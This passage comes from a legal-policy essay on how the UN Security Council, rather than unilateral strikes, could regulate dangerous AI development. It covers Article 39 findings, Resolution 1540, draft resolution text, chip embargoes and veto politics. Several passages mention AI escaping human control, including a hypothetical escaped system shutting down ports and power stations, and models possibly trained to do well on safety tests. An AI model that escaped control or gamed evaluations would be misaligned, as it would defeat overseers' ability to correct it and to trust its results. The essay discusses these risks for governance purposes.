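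A government might instead plead necessity, a defense in customary law for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Necessity fits loss of control better, since it requires no attacker. It might excuse breaking a trade agreement, but it is a poor defense for an air strike, because the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, excludes the plea for breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression.

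### Countries that do not sign

Article XII would apply to non-parties, but under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. The coalition's members could promise one another not to build superintelligence and not to treat a measured strike as aggression, but these promises could not remove a non-party's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter or its right to defend itself if they attacked it.

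The draft is easier to defend when applied to its own members, because a state may consent to the use of force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide and other grave crimes. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years in advance still binds a government that objects at the time of the intervention. If the agreement conflicted with a member's duties under the UN Charter, those duties would prevail under Article 103.

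The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mostly better arguments for going to the Council. These include Chapter VII itself, the UN sanctions on Iran and the inspections in Iraq after 1991, all of which depended on Council decisions. The others include the Stuxnet cyberattack, for which no government has accepted responsibility, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which are legally disputed. Article XII even describes superintelligence as "a threat to global security", which is close to the language of Article 39.

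The Council could also solve the problem of countries that refuse to join the coalition. If the United States and China agreed on the coalition's rules, the only other countries that could veto a resolution making those rules binding on every UN member would be France, Russia and the United Kingdom. If the resolution passed, the United States and China would have much less need to claim self-defense against other countries.

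### A threat without an attacker

The Council can find a threat to peace even when there has been no attack, intent to harm or breach of law. South Africa broke no general rule when it bought arms, nobody intended the Ebola outbreak, and in Resolution 1540 the Council acted against people it could not yet identify. The Council could therefore make a finding about AI without accusing a company or government of wrongdoing.

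Article 39 concerns threats to the *peace*, so an AI disaster that killed many people without causing a conflict might not qualify. In 2014 the Council connected Ebola to peace by finding that the outbreak could lead to unrest in fragile states. AI is more directly connected to conflict, because competition over the technology could itself start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two rivals could each overestimate their own strength. Fear of falling behind could also push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. The Council could base a finding on these dangers without deciding whether superintelligence would cause human extinction.

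### The evidence in 2026

There is strong evidence of what AI could do in the wrong hands. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

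In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI agreed with OpenAI that both newer models meet the company's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The results therefore show what a thief with a stolen copy might do rather than what an ordinary customer could.

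The evidence on loss of control is less certain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

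In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A government opposing a resolution would quote the word "low". Supporters could answer that Article 39 sets no standard of proof, and that limited capability is less reassuring with every new model. Better evidence is also hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests.

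*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act on severe risks without conclusive evidence of how likely they are. Governments disagree about how widely the principle applies. The principle gives states a reason to regulate AI and to vote for a Council resolution, but it does not lower the standard for using force in self-defense.

At present, a Council finding about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks would be easier to defend than one about loss of control. The Council may still act on an uncertain danger, but it would be wise to choose measures it can easily reverse.

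### How AI differs from a weapons program

The Council's earlier resolutions on weapons are an imperfect precedent for AI. A chemical shell has no civilian purpose, whereas an AI model that can break into a company's network can also help the company find and repair its weaknesses. The closest comparison is uranium enrichment, which also has civilian uses. But far more people use AI, so broad sanctions on AI would disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses.

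Scher and colleagues try to limit this damage by letting people use existing AI systems while inspectors block the training of more powerful ones. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than ordinary use did, so inspectors could prevent it by allowing only slow cables. This is a clever idea, but it assumes that existing systems cannot do much to create stronger ones, and METR's November review makes that assumption less safe.

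Private companies lead AI development, but Council resolutions bind governments. The Council can list a company for an asset freeze, as it did with Iran's Bank Sepah, but it normally relies on governments to regulate the companies under their jurisdiction. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that organizations like the UN are often "ill-suited" to the direct participation of private companies, and often strongly opposed to it. Responsibility can also be hard to assign, because a company in one country may employ an engineer in a second who trains a system on chips in a third.

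No widely accepted treaty defines a dangerous AI system. Resolution 1540 took much of its definition of related materials from existing treaties and control lists, but a resolution on AI would probably have to start with computing power. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but they estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many for its R1 model. A numerical limit is easy to state, but systems trained within it become more capable every year as training methods improve, so the Council would need a technical annex that experts could update quickly.

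AI also has no inspectorate like the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites and can report a state to the Council. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not. Anthropic gave METR much more information for the November review but kept the right to remove anything that was not public. This voluntary cooperation is useful, but no Council member could safely base sanctions on reviews when the company being reviewed controls what the reviewers publish.

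Finishing an AI system involves no visible event like a nuclear test, which foreign seismographs can detect. Outsiders may not learn that a company has trained a dangerous model until the company announces it or something goes wrong. The Council could treat a company's own "Critical" rating as a warning sign, as it took North Korea's claim of a test seriously in 2006. But if such ratings led to sanctions, companies would have a reason to test less or keep the results secret.

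### What Resolution 1540 already covers

Resolution 1540 already applies if a terrorist group uses AI to develop a biological weapon, because its ban does not depend on the tools the group uses. In 2016 the Council asked states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out the resolution.

The resolution is less clear about the duties of the company that built the AI system. States must have laws against helping such a group, so a company that knowingly gave the group instructions for making a pathogen should face prosecution. A company deceived by its customer is probably not an accomplice. The resolution also does not clearly require governments to make companies test their models or block dangerous questions.

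An AI model is arguably a "related material" under Resolution 1540, because it is technology that people could use to design a weapon, but only if an international agreement or a national control list already covers it. In January 2025 the United States added the most powerful closed AI models to its export controls, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Countries that want the resolution to cover specialized biological models could add them to their control lists without another Council vote.

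If an AI system tried to make a weapon on its own, a court could stretch the word "entity" in Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor to include it. But nobody had software in mind when the definition was written in 2004, and criminal law cannot deter or punish a program. The state's duty to secure dangerous materials would be more useful, because it applies no matter who or what tries to obtain them.

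The resolution does not cover AI-enabled attacks on computer networks, so the capability that AISI measured falls outside it unless someone uses that capability to obtain one of the listed weapons. It also does not cover a company that loses control of an AI system, or a government that builds a dangerous one for itself. The 1540 Committee could clarify the rules on biological weapons in the review it must complete by December 2027, but the Council would need a new resolution to cover these other dangers.

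### A general resolution on AI

A new general resolution could begin with this finding:

> *Determining* that the development of AI systems capable of causing mass casualties, without effective safeguards against misuse and loss of human control, constitutes a threat to international peace and security,

The drafters should use the word "determining", so that lawyers don't have to argue over whether the Council implied a finding, as they still do over the Iran sanctions. The resolution also needs the words "without effective safeguards", because otherwise the Council would be calling a large and mostly useful industry a threat to the peace. As evidence, the sponsors could cite AISI's results, METR's reviews, the companies' own ratings and the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

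The Council would then invoke Chapter VII and require every state to:

- license companies that train AI systems above a set threshold, and have independent experts test those systems before release;
- make companies protect the systems from theft;
- report serious incidents to a Council committee within a few days;
- make it a crime to knowingly supply AI for an attack intended to cause mass casualties;
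- control exports of the most advanced AI chips.

The resolution should expire after three years unless the Council renews it. This would partly answer India's complaint about Resolution 1540, because the Council would be setting temporary rules while governments negotiated a treaty. An expiry date would also let any permanent member end the rules by vetoing their renewal, but rules that only a new resolution could repeal would be harder to justify for such a new technology.

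A more difficult question is whether to include governments' own AI projects. An AI resolution modeled on 1540 would not cover military laboratories, which would be a serious gap because a system could escape from one as easily as from a company. But if the Council limited military systems everywhere, it would face the Article 26 objection to regulating armaments in general, and the permanent members would be much more likely to refuse. A resolution limited to private developers would be weaker but more realistic.

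Even the limited version would fail today, although its sponsors could probably find nine votes. Of the fifteen members in December 2026, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Panama, Colombia and Liberia seem the most likely to vote yes, and Bahrain, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan and Somalia might join them. These are guesses, since no government has proposed binding rules of this kind.

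Some undecided members would worry about their own access to the technology. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the fear of being left behind as a recurring theme among developing countries in the Council's September 2025 debate. Export controls on chips would add to that fear, so the sponsors would have to offer something in return, such as help with safety testing and access to approved systems.

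None of this would overcome the vetoes. The United States has rejected centralized international control of AI, and Russia wants each state to set its own rules. China might abstain if the text protected developing countries' access to chips, but it would not easily accept foreign inspectors in its companies. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) finds that divisions among the permanent members have already limited agreement on formal Council documents about new technology, most of which would have been far milder than this draft. Five elected members leave at the end of December, but their replacements cannot change the permanent members' positions.

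A resolution about AI and biological weapons alone would have a better chance of passing. Every permanent member has already accepted that terrorists must not acquire such weapons, and President Trump proposed in September 2025 using AI to help enforce the ban on them. The Council could require companies to screen for requests for help making a pathogen. This would leave cyberattacks and loss of control for later, but it would build on duties that states already have.

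### A resolution on one country

The Council usually acts on a particular country after something has happened there, so a country-specific resolution needs an incident. Suppose a state-backed company trains a powerful AI system, a copy escapes, and it shuts down ports and power stations in two neighboring countries. The company starts training a stronger version, and its government refuses to stop the work or admit investigators. The Council could adopt this finding:

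> *Determining* that the continued development of the AI system responsible for these incidents, and the Government's refusal to suspend it, constitute a clear threat to international peace and security,

The finding would be much firmer than a general finding about future systems because it relies on harm that has already crossed borders and on a government's response to that harm. In Resolution 1718, the Council likewise relied on the tension that North Korea's test had already caused. The Council would not be claiming that the government attacked anyone.

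The members would want records from the damaged networks, a technical comparison with the company's model, and evidence of where the training was taking place, which could come from chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers. National intelligence agencies would supply much of this information, and the errors about Iraq's weapons in 2002 are a good reason for the Council to ask independent experts to check it.

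The measures could come under Article 41, which rules out force:

- The government must suspend training of the system and admit inspectors.
- Other states must stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the country.
- Cloud companies elsewhere must not rent computing power to the developer.
- States must freeze the assets of the people and companies responsible.
- The Council will lift these measures once inspectors confirm that the suspension is complete and the developer has adequate safeguards.

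A suspension like the one the Council demanded of Iran would suit dangerous AI development better than the irreversible end it demanded of North Korea, because an AI system may have legitimate uses and its developer may be able to make it safe.

A chip embargo could work better than many of the sanctions on North Korea, because so few companies supply AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes machines essential for producing them. However, China's own chip industry is growing, and an embargo would not disable chips a country already had. It would become more effective over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years.

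The vote would depend on which country the resolution targeted. A resolution against a country with no permanent seat and no powerful allies might get twelve or thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining, especially if the countries harmed had asked for it. The resolution on Iran's attacks on the Gulf states passed this way in March 2026. If the country hosted large American data centers or was a close partner of China or Russia, the permanent member protecting it would probably demand weaker measures or veto the resolution.

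The same facts would not lead to a finding against the United States or China, because either government could veto a finding about its own companies. The veto would block the finding even if the other fourteen members voted for it, which is very unlikely because some would be allies or trading partners. Since American and Chinese companies build the leading systems, the Council cannot use sanctions to limit the most advanced AI development unless the government concerned allows it.

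This is the most serious objection to relying on the Council, but it is a political objection to how the Council works and does not show that AI falls outside Article 39. States could not rely on self-defense instead, because bombing an American or Chinese data center before any attack would be unlawful and would risk nuclear war.

### Speed and pretext

Critics could also say that the Council is too slow. It can move quickly after an obvious event, as it did on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. But the permanent members took about seven months to draft Resolution 1540. AI systems took roughly as long to go from their first success on AISI's small network to defeating its hardest one, so a text on AI could be out of date by the time the Council votes on it.

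The Council could make some decisions in advance. A general resolution could stop chip exports to a country thirty days after inspectors report that it has refused access, unless the Council votes otherwise. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, a single permanent member could not veto the measures. The permanent members accepted such a procedure in 2015, but only for Iran. They would be unlikely to accept it for themselves, so it would mainly help against other countries.

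Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines in their draft. A party would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, and a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before attacking. The Council could give an AI inspectorate similar deadlines, which would be useful whether or not anyone could lawfully use force afterward.

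If AI progress became so fast that a system went from harmless to uncontrollable in days, both the Council and a state's air force might be too slow to respond. The High-level Panel's argument that a distant threat leaves time for other measures would then hold only before those last days. That is a reason to regulate early, when the threat is not yet imminent and the Council can act on it but a state cannot lawfully use force on its own.

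Governments could use AI safety as a pretext for either Council action or self-defense. The United States and China compete over AI, and either could call a rival's project unsafe to protect its own companies. A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so it is hard to pass one for a single country's commercial benefit. The Council can also lift sanctions if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A government that claims self-defense judges its own case first, and an air strike cannot be undone. Article XII sensibly bans pretexts, but its review comes after the attack.

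The permanent members could still use the Council against weaker countries while protecting their own companies. Clear published thresholds, independent testing and an expiry date would limit this abuse but not end it, because a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

### If the Council is blocked

After a veto, states would still have a right of self-defense if an armed attack occurred, including one carried out with AI. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense would extend that right to an attack that was about to begin. But a veto would not give states a right to attack a laboratory because of what it might build.

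The Council would have a few options that no veto can stop. Nine members could vote to put AI on the agenda and invite experts, since those are procedural decisions. The secretary-general could bring a dangerous project to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter without waiting for a government to ask. Members could also propose a recommendation under Chapter VI, and a permanent member that was a party to the dispute would have to abstain from the vote. The recommendation would not be binding, and Council members have seldom enforced the duty to abstain, but a veto cast in breach of it would be easier to challenge.

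The General Assembly could then take up the matter. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly when a veto has blocked action on a threat to the peace. The Assembly could recommend that states stop selling chips to the country or tighten their own rules, but it could not order them to. The 1950 resolution mentions recommending force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A recommendation might still attract broad support. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that 159 states voted for an Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. But that resolution did not call for a halt to AI development.

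Governments can also act without the UN, as long as they do not use force. If their trade agreements allow it, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could agree to sell them only to buyers that accept inspections. This could restrain most countries, but would have less effect on the United States, which designs most of the chips, or on China, which is learning to make its own.

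For the United States and China, the most promising option is an agreement with each other. Much of what Scher and colleagues propose, such as counting chips, inspecting data centers and protecting whistleblowers, does not depend on Article XII, so the two countries could adopt those parts and leave out the claim of self-defense. Either could still withdraw or stop cooperating if it believed the other was cheating.
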